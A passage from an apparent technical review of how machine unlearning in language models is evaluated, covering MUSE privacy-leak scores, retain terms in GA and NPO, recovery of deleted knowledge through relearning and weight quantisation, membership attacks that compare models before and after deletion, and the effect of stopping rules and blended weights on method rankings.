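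Further training can also bring knowledge back. 新智元 describes a 2024 paper in which Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the deleted facts, then asked about other deleted facts that nobody could infer from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88 per cent of its level before unlearning. The two groups had to be independent, because a test can otherwise teach the model the information it is meant to detect. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes as a general principle that tests should add as little information as possible to the model.

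A model may also be able to infer a deleted fact from knowledge it was supposed to keep. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that related knowledge often made this possible, even when that knowledge was weak. A retrained model would have the same related knowledge, so such an inference counts against an unlearning method only if the unlearned model makes it more often than the retrained one.

How hard the tester should try to recover deleted data depends on who will have access to the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that no standard benchmark covers an attacker who has the model's weights and adapts to the unlearning method. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access.

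## Why training on retained data can protect utility without protecting privacy

In the MUSE tests by Lee and colleagues, retain terms preserved much of the utility that gradient ascent (GA) and NPO otherwise destroyed. But every model that kept any utility still revealed which news articles it had unlearned.

### Utility and PrivLeak on the news articles

Lee and colleagues count a PrivLeak between −5 and +5 per cent as a pass. Scores below that range mean under-unlearning, and scores above it mean over-unlearning. The table also shows how closely each model's continuations of the deleted articles match the real text, and how well it answers questions about them. The target in the last two columns is the retrained model's score, not zero.

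| Model, MUSE news | Utility | PrivLeak | Continuing deleted articles | Answering questions about them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2 | −99.8% | 58.4 | 63.9 |
| Retrained | 55.0 | 0% | 20.8 | 33.1 |
| GA | 0.0 | +5.2% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GA with retain loss | 27.3 | +108.1% | 4.9 | 31.0 |
| GA with KL term | 44.8 | −96.1% | 27.4 | 50.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | +24.4% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 40.5 | +105.8% | 1.2 | 54.6 |
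| NPO with KL term | 45.4 | −95.8% | 26.9 | 49.0 |

None of these methods passed. GA came closest, missing by 0.2 points, but it had no utility left. Its low score is probably a result of that collapse, since a model that predicts all text badly is unlikely to predict deleted articles worse than new ones.

These figures come from the preprint by Lee and colleagues, who repeat in the abstract of their 2025 ICLR version that only one algorithm avoids severe leakage. On the news data, only plain GA does so, but its near pass may not be reliable. When Fan and colleagues ran the same benchmark, GA scored +20.1 per cent. Their results for the extreme scores were much closer to the preprint's, at +108.1 for GA with a retain loss and +108.9 for NPO with one.

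The two NPO runs with retain terms make the cleanest comparison because they used the same forget loss, learning rate and batch size, and both ran for ten epochs. Their utility scores are statistically hard to tell apart, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 34.7 to 46.2 for the retain loss and 39.8 to 51.1 for the KL term. Yet one model showed far less familiarity with the deleted articles than with unseen ones, and the other showed far more, a difference that a developer could not detect from utility alone.

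The other two columns don't reliably show whether privacy was protected either. NPO with a retain loss almost never continued a deleted article correctly, and did so far less often than the retrained model, but it answered questions about those articles much better. The continuation score alone could therefore be mistaken for evidence of thorough deletion, even though the model still knew too many of the facts.

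NPO with the KL term came close to the retrained model at continuing deleted articles, but its PrivLeak hardly differed from the original model's, probably because PrivLeak depends on rankings. Suppose all the deleted articles have a Min-K% score of −1 before unlearning and −3 afterwards, while unseen articles stay at −5. The deleted articles have moved halfway to the unseen ones, but each still ranks as more familiar than every unseen article, so PrivLeak doesn't change. Lee and colleagues' plot of the underlying scores supports this explanation. They describe GA with the KL term as showing only "slight under-unlearning", although its PrivLeak is −96.1. Even so, an attacker needs only the ranking to tell deleted articles from unseen ones.

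*EvoMU* (2026) notes that Min-K% Prob can vary considerably with the sample of texts, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals for PrivLeak, so the gap between GA's 5.2 and the threshold of 5 is probably meaningless. *GUARD* (2025) also repeats earlier advice to read PrivLeak cautiously on the news data because the articles are time-dependent. If the unseen articles were newer than the deleted ones, a model might assign them lower probabilities for that reason alone. This is a smaller concern here because MUSE divides the articles at random and the retrained model's AUC is 0.47, close to chance. Neither sampling variation nor the articles' dates could plausibly explain a swing from −96 to +106.

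### How the Harry Potter results differ

On the books, no GA or NPO run over-unlearned. The table includes the number of epochs because it varied a good deal.

| Model, MUSE books | Utility | PrivLeak | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.9 | −57.5% | |
| Retrained | 74.5 | 0% | |
| GA | 0.0 | −25.0% | 1 |
| GA with retain loss | 10.7 | −26.5% | 1 |
| GA with KL term | 37.2 | −40.2% | 5 |
| NPO | 0.0 | −24.3% | 1 |
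| NPO with retain loss | 22.8 | −30.8% | 1 |
| NPO with KL term | 44.6 | −43.5% | 4 |

The KL term was again associated with higher utility and a PrivLeak closer to the original model's. With the retain loss, PrivLeak stayed negative, whereas it had risen above 100 on the news articles.

This may be because these runs were so short. MUSE processes about 65,000 tokens per update, so one epoch on the novels takes only about 17 updates, compared with roughly 120 for ten epochs on the news articles. With more training, the retain-loss runs might have over-unlearned the novels too, though the models' utility was already very low.

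Another reason could be the choice of unseen text. For the news data, the unseen texts are BBC articles, like the retain set. Training on retained articles may therefore help the model keep predicting unseen ones while the forget loss lowers the probability of the deleted ones. For the books, the unseen texts come from the Harry Potter novels, like the forget set, while the retain set is wiki pages. Lowering the probability of the deleted passages probably makes the unseen ones less likely too, so the gap between them changes less. No experiment has separated this effect from the length of training.

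The retained text also overlaps more in subject with the forgotten text for the books than for the news. *GROM*, which edits a model's weights in a single calculation, used a retain weight of 80 for the books and 10 for the news, because the wiki pages and the novels describe the same fictional world. Training on those pages could help preserve what the model learned from the novels. But it can't be the main cause of the negative scores, because GA and NPO also scored negative without any retain data.

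The membership test seems to work less well on the books. The original model continued passages from the novels almost perfectly, with an overlap of 99.8, so its PrivLeak should be near −100, but it was only −57.5. Lee and colleagues also report a PrivLeak of +56.5 on the books for *Who's Harry Potter*, a method that lowers the probability of tokens that further training on the forget set makes more likely. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the retrained model's AUC can be at most 1/1.565, or 0.64. If it is near that limit, GA's score of −25.0 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.48, which is almost chance. GA's apparent under-unlearning on the books could then come largely from the retrained baseline.

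### What the training objective leaves out

A model passes a membership test if it responds to forget examples and unseen ones in about the same way. But the training objective includes neither unseen examples nor a retrained model. *LUME*, a benchmark created for a SemEval 2025 shared task, explicitly limits unlearning methods to the forget set and a subset of the retained data.

The objective therefore has no term that identifies the right loss on the forget set. This much follows from the formulas and needs no experiment. For NPO, suppose a forget answer has $n$ tokens, and its average loss per token has risen from $\ell_0$ in the original model to $\ell$. The weight on its gradient is then

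$$W=\frac{2}{1+e^{\beta n(\ell-\ell_0)}}.$$

The weight depends on how far the loss $\ell$ has risen, but not on the loss on unseen examples. To stop $\ell$ at that level, a method would need a weight that reached zero there and turned negative beyond it, so that training lowered $\ell$ again.

Suppose a retrained model would have an average loss of 1.1 on each of two 20-token answers. The original model has a loss of 0.1 on the first, which it memorised well, and 0.6 on the second. With $\beta=0.1$, NPO's weight when each answer's loss reaches 1.1 is 0.24 for the first and 0.54 for the second. NPO is therefore still raising both losses when it should stop. Its weight on the second answer is more than twice as large, although that answer's loss had to rise only half as much. GA would apply full weight to both.

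The loss on the forget set stops rising when the weight on the forget examples becomes negligible, the retain term resists further changes to shared parameters, or the developer ends the run. Nothing in the objective makes it stop at the model's loss on unseen text. A run could still end near that level by chance, so experiments are needed to show how often methods miss it. In MUSE, all eight methods missed the pass range on both datasets.

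### Why the two retain terms miss in different directions

The KL term may keep the deleted articles familiar to the model, though this step in the argument is less certain. The term keeps the model close to the original, which had memorised those articles. It never uses the articles, so any such effect is indirect. Many changes that would make them less familiar would probably also disturb the predictions on retained text, and the term penalises that.

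The retain loss restricts the model less, since it only requires the correct next token on retained text to be likely. A model can do this while assigning very different probabilities to other tokens and other texts, so the forget loss can more easily make the deleted articles less likely than the unseen ones.

Lee and colleagues' results fit this account. For both GA and NPO, on both datasets, PrivLeak was lower with the KL term than with the retain loss. Longer training doesn't explain the difference. On the book data, the KL runs lasted four or five epochs and the retain-loss runs only one. The KL runs still stayed closer to the original model. On the news data, NPO ran for ten epochs with either term.

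Lee and colleagues also found that NPO with a retain loss made the news articles in the forget, retain and hold-out sets less familiar to the model. The retain loss therefore didn't fully preserve the model's familiarity with articles outside the forget set, and the forget set stood out because its familiarity fell the most.

These experiments show that the two terms lead to different outcomes, but they don't establish why. A direct test would vary the weight on each term and track the loss on forget, retained and unseen text throughout the run. It would also compare the two terms at equal utility and with the same amount of training. The weights matter because a very weak KL term should allow over-unlearning, and a very strong retain loss could prevent the model from forgetting much.

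### What the stopping rule contributes

On the news data, PrivLeak started at −99.8 and ended above +105 when GA or NPO used a retain loss. It must have passed close to zero, unless it jumped from one side to the other in a single update. The model may therefore have had a good PrivLeak score at some point during training, but the developer had no signal to stop there. The model's utility at that point is unknown.

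MUSE ends a run once utility falls below the retrained model's, without checking privacy. The PrivLeak scores therefore depend on this stopping rule as well as on the method, and a different rule could change their size or even their sign. Plain GA stopped after one epoch on the news data because the model's utility had collapsed, and a second epoch might have produced quite a different score.

The stopping epochs that Lee and colleagues list also fit poorly with the rule. On the books, the run that combined NPO with the KL term stopped at the fourth epoch with a utility of 44.6. If the developers had followed the rule, its utility would have been at least 74.5 after each of the first three epochs and then dropped by 30 points in the fourth. That is possible but unlikely, because the original model started at 66.9 and the KL term pulls the model towards it. The developers may have chosen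 some stopping points in another way.

A developer could monitor privacy directly by calculating the AUC during training and stopping when it reaches about 0.5. This wouldn't require a retrained model, but it would require text that the model has never seen and that closely resembles the deleted material. Such text may be hard to find for one person's records. The final test would need a second set of unseen text, because the first would already have influenced when training stopped.

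An AUC of 0.5 can also hide risks to individual records, as the per-example tests by Naderloui and colleagues showed. If NPO suppresses a weakly memorised answer too much and a strongly memorised one too little, no single stopping point is right for both.

### Why forget quality can improve at the same time

The results on TOFU do not necessarily contradict this argument, because forget quality and membership inference measure different things. Moderate retain weights improved forget quality on TOFU as well as utility, so a retain term can make some of a model's responses more like a retrained model's. But forget quality uses the truth ratio, which stays the same if right and wrong answers become less likely by the same factor. Min-K% Prob, a membership inference test, uses the probability of the deleted text itself, so it detects such a drop.

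Fan and colleagues' TOFU results probably contain an example. Their table has a column for the true answers about forgotten authors headed "1-Prob.", meaning one minus the probability. But the entry for GA is zero, which would mean that a collapsed model gave the true answers a probability of one, so for the unlearning methods the column seems to list the probability itself. If so, the average probability of a true answer was 0.06 after NPO with a retain loss and 0.03 after SimNPO, compared with 0.15 in the retrained model.

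Both methods would then have pushed the answers well below the right level, even though their forget quality was 0.79 and 0.99. A membership test on these answers would probably detect over-unlearning. TOFU's standard form has no hold-out set, so its main scores wouldn't reveal it.

### Privacy scores for a later method

SimNPO's weight doesn't depend on the original model, so with $\beta=1$ it would give the two 20-token answers in the example the same weight once their average loss reached 1.1. That weight would still be about half its maximum, so SimNPO would also keep raising the loss past the target.

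Fan and colleagues' results show roughly this kind of improvement. On the news data, SimNPO had slightly higher utility than NPO and a PrivLeak of +72.9, compared with NPO's +108.9. If the retrained model's AUC was 0.47, as in Lee and colleagues' tests, SimNPO's was about 0.81. An attacker who knew to choose the less familiar text would still pick out the deleted article in about four pairs out of five.

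On the books, Fan and colleagues give SimNPO's PrivLeak as −19.8 in their table and −31.2 in the text. Both values are well outside MUSE's pass range. SimNPO also kept much more utility on the books than NPO did, so better utility and better privacy scores don't always conflict. But SimNPO's loss has no term for unseen examples, and improving one score doesn't guarantee improving the other.

### Deleted knowledge can return when weights are rounded

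A model that stays close to the original carries another risk. Developers often shrink a model before release by *quantisation*, which stores each weight at lower precision. Quantisation to 4 bits per weight rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values.

Suppose weights are rounded to values from −0.08 to 0.07 in steps of 0.01. A weight of 0.032 in the original model becomes 0.03. The AdamW optimiser moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each update, so 120 updates at MUSE's learning rate of 0.00001 would move it by about 0.001 at most. Unlearning might leave the weight at 0.033, which also rounds to 0.03, so rounding would erase the effect of unlearning on that weight. A change survives rounding only if it moves the weight past the midpoint between two of the available values.

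*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) used the MUSE measures to test how much forgotten knowledge returns when an unlearned model's weights are rounded to 4 bits. Models unlearned with some constraint to protect utility kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before rounding, and 83 per cent after it. Most of the models also scored higher on retained knowledge after rounding, so rounding reversed some of the damage to utility along with the deletion.

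Plain GA was the exception, because its model still seemed to have forgotten everything after rounding. The paper calls this result misleading because the model, trained without a constraint, had lost all its utility, and rounding did not restore it.

The conference abstract of *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* describes a fundamental tension between preserving utility and preventing this kind of recovery. The tension applies to methods that protect utility by making only small changes to the weights. It may not apply to every method, because a change large enough to survive rounding doesn't have to damage retained knowledge if it affects the right weights. The average of 83 per cent combines several methods, so it doesn't show whether the KL term or the retain loss leaves more knowledge to recover.

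*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* also finds that ordinary training of all the weights often changes them too little for the unlearning to survive 4-bit rounding. To make the changes last, it freezes the original weights and trains small adapters to do the unlearning, which concentrates the changes enough to survive rounding. The paper tests this on Llama-2-7B with MUSE data.

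Recovery by rounding matters for privacy because it requires no knowledge of the deleted data. Anyone who downloads the weights can do it in minutes, and a developer can do it by accident when preparing a smaller version for release. A developer therefore needs to repeat the privacy and forgetting tests on the rounded model, since the results for the full-precision model may not apply.

### How a deletion can expose the data that stays

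Deleting some people's data can also weaken the privacy of people whose data is retained. Someone who can query a model both before and after unlearning can compare the answers and learn more about the retained data than they could from either version alone. This access is realistic, because a person who requests a deletion may query both versions to check that it worked, and anyone can keep an old copy of an open-weight model.

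Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with image classifiers in *Dual-View Inference Attack*. Their attack measures how much the model's confidence in an image's correct label changes after the deletion. For a memorised image that remains in the training data, confidence might fall from 0.99 to 0.98. For an image the model never saw, it might fall from 0.70 to 0.55, because the model has lost some of the examples that helped it to generalise. The attacker trains shadow models to learn what changes to expect for each group, then decides which group a given image fits better.

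In the main tests, Xue and colleagues retrained each classifier without 5 per cent of its training images. The table shows how often the attack correctly identified whether an image was in the retained data; guessing would be right half the time.

| Images and classifier | Original model only | Retrained model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ALLCNN | 82.2% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 84.2% | 85.8% | 93.9% |
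| SVHN, ALLCNN | 68.7% | 69.6% | 82.2% |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 70.0% | 70.2% | 82.1% |

The retrained model alone exposed the retained images only slightly more than the original did. Most of the added risk came from comparing the two models. Retraining is the ideal form of deletion, so even a perfect unlearning method wouldn't remove this risk.

The attacks were generally less accurate when the developer used GA or another approximate method. Xue and colleagues attribute this to the greater effect of these methods on retained data, which makes the model's predictions on that data less stable. A retain term that works well keeps those predictions stable, and the attacker looks for that stability, so better utility could make the retained data easier to identify. Xue and colleagues didn't test this, and they studied only image classification.

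Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, used an attack to sort examples into three groups: deleted, retained and never seen. The attack compares the probability of the correct label before and after unlearning. Retained examples tend to have a high probability both times, and unseen ones a lower probability both times. Deleted examples start high and then fall. The attack uses both the difference between the two probabilities and their sum, because the difference doesn't separate retained from unseen examples well and the sum doesn't separate deleted from unseen ones.

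Fu and colleagues also ran an existing membership test on image classifiers before and after unlearning. With GA, the share of retained images that the test correctly identified as training data rose from 79.1 to 88.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 71.1 to 82.9 per cent on TinyImageNet. These figures don't include false alarms, so part of the increase could come from the test becoming more likely to label any image as training data. Fu and colleagues explain that, once the deleted examples are gone, training fits the retained ones more closely and widens the gap between them and everything else.

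Their experiments with text are more relevant to language models. They trained Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model, to classify sentences by sentiment (the SST5 dataset) and news documents by topic (News20). They then removed 2 per cent of the training examples by retraining without them, GA with a retain loss, or NPO with a retain loss. The table gives the attack's *F1 score* for each group, which combines the share of the group that the attack found with the share of its guesses of that group that were right. Random guessing among three groups of equal size would score about 33.

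| Method | SST5, retained | SST5, deleted | News20, retained | News20, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 74.0 | 71.1 | 67.0 | 58.0 |
| GA with retain loss | 71.7 | 56.1 | 60.2 | 53.4 |
| NPO with retain loss | 71.3 | 60.4 | 67.2 | 58.4 |

In all six cases, the attack identified retained examples better than deleted ones. An evaluation of the forget set alone would have missed the group that was easier to identify. The results don't show how much of this exposure existed before unlearning, because Fu and colleagues' before-and-after comparison covers only the image classifiers.

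The risk for a large chatbot could be much smaller. The SST5 model had overfitted: it was 99.2 per cent accurate on its training data but 46.3 per cent accurate on new sentences. Fu and colleagues' tests on images show that the attack works better on overfitted models. A language model trained on most of its text only once or twice should respond more similarly to retained and unseen text. The attack also relies on the probability of a single correct label, and neither group tested models that write free text. Text that a developer has used repeatedly in fine-tuning is probably the most exposed.

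Defences reduce utility or give only limited protection. On the SST5 model, Fu and colleagues tried showing users only the predicted label, which lowered the attack's overall F1 score from 73.7 to 66.3 without affecting accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered the F1 score to 49.7 but also cut accuracy on new sentences from 46.3 to 42.1 per cent. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training, reduced the attack to about the level of guessing, but accuracy fell to 31.2 per cent. A developer who runs a model as an online service can also withdraw the old version once the new one is available. This prevents new comparisons, but an attacker can still use answers they have already saved.

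## How to compare methods that trade utility against forgetting

The same unlearning method can leave a model almost unchanged or wreck it, depending on the learning rate, the weight on the retain term and when training stops. Each combination of settings gives one point on a curve that runs from little forgetting to collapse. If a paper reports only one point per method, the differences it finds may come from the settings as much as from the methods.

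### One method, many scores

Das and Roy trace part of such a curve for their method, LOCUS, which looks for the parts of a network that a hazardous skill depends on and changes only some of the weights there. When LOCUS was allowed to change 1 per cent of the weights in Qwen3-8B, accuracy on WMDP's hazardous questions fell from 62.1 to 41.2 per cent, and the model kept 96.1 per cent of its utility. At 5 per cent of the weights, accuracy fell a little further, to 38.8 per cent, but the model kept only 91.8 per cent of its utility. A results table with a single entry for LOCUS could have reported either pair of numbers.

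A test can be unfair even when every model gets the same settings. In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran standard methods on two sizes of the OLMo language model, using the same learning rate and batch size and ten epochs for each. The 7-billion-parameter model forgot too much, and the 1-billion-parameter model forgot too little.

Some papers merge forgetting and utility into one number. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, propose a method that steers a model's internal activations towards those that make it say it can't answer. They score it by

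$$\mathrm{DS}=100\sqrt{F^2+(1-R)^2},$$

where $F$ is the overlap with the true answers on the forget set and $R$ the overlap on retained data. Lower is better. A model with $F=0.3$ and $R=1$ scores 30, and so does one with $F=0$ and $R=0.7$, although only the second has lost retained knowledge. The formula also sets the wrong target. On TOFU, a model that has never seen the authors still overlaps with the true answers by about 0.36, so perfect deletion would score about 36 and rank below both.

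### What each stopping rule favours

The simplest way to compare methods is to train each for the same number of epochs, but this favours methods whose updates shrink on their own. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) used five epochs on TOFU. When Llama-2-7B had to forget 5 per cent of the authors, the average weight in NPO's gradient fell to nearly zero soon after the first epoch, and the model hardly changed after that. Gradient ascent (GA) also suppressed the forget set early, but its later updates only did more damage, so GA would have compared better in a shorter run.

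Zhang and colleagues ran ten epochs, but their main comparison plots each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. This rule favours GA, because its peak is brief and a developer without a retrained model couldn't find it. NPO still had better forget quality, which is more convincing given that the rule favours GA. The rule is less fair for comparing utility, because a method whose forget quality keeps improving until the tenth epoch has its utility measured after ten epochs of damage. Taking the highest of ten values also favours methods whose scores fluctuate widely.

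In MUSE, Lee and colleagues stop unlearning at the first epoch in which utility falls below the retrained model's. They score the model after that fall, which favours methods that lose utility gradually. A gradual method ends just below the retrained model's utility, while one that collapses within an epoch scores zero, even if the model was usable partway through. An epoch on the news articles is about 12 updates, so a developer could easily check utility more often.

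| Stopping rule | Methods it favours | Needs a retrained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of epochs | those that slow down by themselves, such as NPO | no |
| Peak forget quality | those with a brief peak, such as GA | yes |
| First fall below the retrained model's utility | those that lose utility gradually | yes |

### Matching utility by blending weights

Wang and colleagues try to remove the effect of stopping too late by bringing every unlearned model back to about the same utility, then comparing how much each has forgotten.

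They measure both with *extraction strength*, which depends on how much of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest exactly. If an answer has $|y|$ tokens and the model needs the first $k$, the score is $1-k/|y|$. A model that finishes a 20-token answer after seeing 5 tokens scores 0.75. Wang and colleagues chose this measure from five candidates because its scores before various attacks, such as further training on the deleted data, generally correlated most closely with its scores afterwards.

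To adjust utility, they blend the original weights $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ with the unlearned weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\alpha\,\theta.$$

The blended model is the original model at $\alpha=0$ and the unlearned one at $\alpha=1$. The comparison uses the largest $\alpha$ that keeps extraction strength on 400 retained questions, which play no part in unlearning, above a set share of its original value (95 per cent for Phi-1.5 and 90 per cent for Llama-2-7B). Extraction strength on both the retained questions and the forget set falls fairly steadily as $\alpha$ rises, so a binary search can find this value. The method whose blended model has the lowest extraction strength on the forget set ranks best.

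Blending requires no further training. One could instead retune each method until it reached the target utility, but each attempt would require another unlearning run, and Wang and colleagues found that models responded too abruptly to changes in the settings.

This example uses invented numbers to show how a ranking can reverse. The original model correctly answers 80 per cent of retained questions and 90 per cent of forget questions. A developer applies unlearning methods A and B to separate copies of the model, then blends each result with the original.

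| $\alpha$ | A: retained | A: forget set | B: retained | B: forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| 0.25 | 76 | 75 | 79 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 72 | 60 | 77 | 45 |
| 0.75 | 55 | 25 | 72 | 25 |
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 64 | 20 |

Without blending, A seems to forget better, since its model answers only 5 per cent of the forget questions, against 20 per cent for B. Suppose the developer requires 90 per cent of the original utility, a retained score of 72. A reaches that level at $\alpha=0.5$, where the model answers 60 per cent of the forget questions. B reaches it at $\alpha=0.75$ and answers only 25 per cent, so B is the better method at that level of utility.

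### How the rankings changed

Wang and colleagues' tests had a similar result. The table gives extraction strength after Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 5 per cent of the TOFU authors. The original model scored 0.83 on retained questions and 0.77 on the forget set.

| Method | Retained, unblended | Forget set, unblended | Retained, blended | Forget set, blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
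| GA with KL term | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| NPO with KL term | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Before blending, NPO had the worst forgetting score of the four methods. After blending, it was almost level with the best, while plain GA fell from joint first to last, with nearly all the deleted answers restored. Wang and colleagues report that changing the required level of utility didn't alter the order of the methods in this test.

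The ranking of the methods depended on the size of the deletion. When the model had to forget 1 per cent of the authors, GA scored 0.13 and NPO 0.25 (lower is better). At 10 per cent, NPO scored 0.37 and GA 0.49. Gradient difference, which is GA with a retain loss, had the best score in both cases (0.03 and 0.10). Wang and colleagues conclude that GA remains competitive if it has a retain term with a well-chosen weight.

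That weight matters as much as the choice of method. In the 5 per cent test, they used a weight of 2 for gradient difference, which gave a blended forget score of 0.34. Their tuning results show that a weight of 4 would have given 0.09, slightly better than the leading method. For NPO, raising the weight on the KL term from 1 to 20 lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.11. Blending corrects for a run that went too far, but it can't make up for poorly chosen settings.

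The match in utility is also only approximate. With a floor of 90 per cent, every blended Llama model should score at least 0.745 on retained questions, but three of the four in the table score 0.71 or 0.72. This may be because the search, as published, returns the last blend it tried even if that blend fell below the floor. Those three models therefore gave up slightly more utility than GA did, which makes forgetting easier. The difference is too small to explain GA's last place, but it could easily have changed the order of the top two.

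A deeper limitation is that training didn't follow the straight line between the two sets of weights. If GA collapses after thirty steps and runs for thirty more, blending must pull it most of the way back to the original model. The result doesn't show what GA would have achieved if the developer had stopped at step twenty. Dorna and colleagues add that extraction strength alone doesn't measure privacy, or whether the model writes fluently when asked about the deleted subject.

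### Matching forgetting and comparing utility

The opposite approach fixes how much the model must forget and compares the utility that remains. In the invented example, both models answer 25 per cent of the forget questions at $\alpha=0.75$, where A has a retained score of 55 and B has 72. If the developer can accept no more than 5 per cent, only A qualifies, regardless of how much utility it loses.

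Das and Roy compare methods at roughly equal forgetting. These are their results for Qwen3-8B, with standard deviations over three runs. The third method steers the model's internal representations.

| Method | Accuracy on hazardous questions | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|
| GA | 39.8 ± 0.9 | 87.4 ± 1.5 |
| Gradient difference | 41.3 ± 0.8 | 91.2 ± 1.1 |
| Representation-based | 42.9 ± 0.8 | 94.0 ± 0.9 |
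| LOCUS | 38.9 ± 0.7 | 95.8 ± 0.8 |

Among the first three methods, those that kept more utility also forgot less, and at this level of forgetting, a small increase can come with a larger loss of utility. When Das and Roy let LOCUS change more weights, utility fell by 4.3 points over the last 2.4 points of forgetting. If the other methods lose utility at a similar rate, the 3.1-point difference in accuracy between GA and the representation-based method could account for more than 5 points of the 6.6-point difference in their utility.

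LOCUS forgot slightly more than the others and still kept the most utility, so imprecise matching can't explain its lead. Its lead might instead come from the choice of settings. With 5 per cent of the weights trainable, LOCUS reached practically the same accuracy (38.8) but kept only 91.8 per cent of its utility, about as much as gradient difference.

The level of forgetting at which a paper matches its methods also matters. Guessing would score about 25 per cent on these questions, so a model that scores 39 per cent still has more than a third of its original advantage over guessing. A ranking at this level may not hold for a developer who needs the knowledge removed.

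The better approach depends on what the developer can't give up. If a law or safety policy requires deletion, the required level of forgetting is fixed, so it is more useful to compare methods on utility. For the removal of individual records, that level should match a model retrained without them rather than be as high as possible. If a company can tolerate only a small loss of quality, it makes more sense to match methods on utility and compare how much each can delete within that limit.

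### SemEval-2025 Task 4 and its MMLU threshold

Competitions need a single ranking, and the competition run by Ramakrishna and colleagues shows how much that ranking can depend on a rule that excludes damaged models. It received more than 100 submissions from 24 teams. The models had to forget invented short stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Teams submitted code instead of finished models, and the organisers ran it within a time limit on forget and retain sets that the teams had never seen. Otherwise, a team could have retrained a model on the retain set alone.

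The final score was the plain average of three numbers. The *task score* was a harmonic mean of 12 measures of forgetting and retention. The *membership score* was $1-2\,|\mathrm{AUC}-0.5|$, which is 1 when a membership test does no better than chance. The third was accuracy on MMLU. A collapsed model can score well on the first two, so for the larger model the organisers excluded any submission with an MMLU score below 0.371, which is 75 per cent of the original model's 0.494.

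| Team, 7-billion-parameter model | Task score | Membership score | MMLU | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

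Without the threshold, SHA256 would have won with a model that was close to guessing on MMLU. In the plain average, a drop in MMLU accuracy from 0.494 to 0.275 lowers the final score by only 0.07 points, and a drop to just above the threshold lowers it by 0.04. The threshold was therefore the main protection for utility, and teams had little reason to stay far above it. Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that many teams deliberately stopped unlearning just before their models reached it.

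The threshold also missed damage to material closer to the deleted text. AILS-NTUA's winning model scored only 0.49 for continuing retained short stories and 0.56 for retained Wikipedia biographies, while YNU's model scored 0.90 and 0.75. According to the organisers, the winning model also reportedly produced garbage in response to certain prompts.

Most teams did badly on the membership score. ZJUKLAB scored 0.048, which means its AUC was about 0.02 or 0.98. The formula discards the sign of the AUC's difference from 0.5, so the score doesn't show whether the model had forgotten too little or too much. AILS-NTUA trained small adapters with gradient difference and mixed small chunks of the forget set with a much larger sample of retained data. This may have helped it avoid both errors, though the competition didn't isolate the effect.

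The organisers couldn't apply the threshold to the smaller model, because its MMLU score was close to chance even before unlearning. MMLU can't show that unlearning has damaged a model that never did well on it. SHA256 came second on the smaller model.

### Testing the measures themselves

Any comparison also depends on whether its measures work. In the OpenUnlearning project, Dorna and colleagues tested 12 measures of what a model still knows about the forget set. They combined each measure's score for detecting knowledge with its robustness to compression and to relearning. If further training on the forget set raised a retrained model's score by 0.2 and an unlearned model's by 0.4, the measure's robustness to relearning would be 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

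Extraction strength ranked first with a combined score of 0.85, which supports Wang and colleagues' choice. *Exact memorisation*, the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding text, ranked second with 0.80. The truth ratio detected knowledge best but scored only 0.43 for relearning, so models that passed it often recovered the facts quickly. The four membership tests ranked between seventh and last.

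These results may not carry over to other models and data. ROUGE ranked eighth in Dorna and colleagues' tests on TOFU, but ROUGE-L ranked second of 13 when *Open-MMUnlearning* applied much the same procedure to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes images as well as text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, ranked first. Low robustness may also come from the unlearning methods, because a model that hides facts poorly will make any measure look unreliable. All 12 measures in OpenUnlearning concern the forget set. Dorna and colleagues used model utility to discard badly damaged models but didn't test whether it detects damage.

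They then compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU and found that the ranking depended on which scores they combined. The table gives the harmonic mean of forgetting, privacy and utility, and the same mean without privacy. We calculated the retrained model's score without privacy from its forgetting and utility scores, because the paper lists the figure that includes privacy in both places. UNDIAL trains a model to match its own earlier predictions, but with lower probabilities for the tokens to be forgotten.

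| Method | With privacy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.009 | 0.87 |
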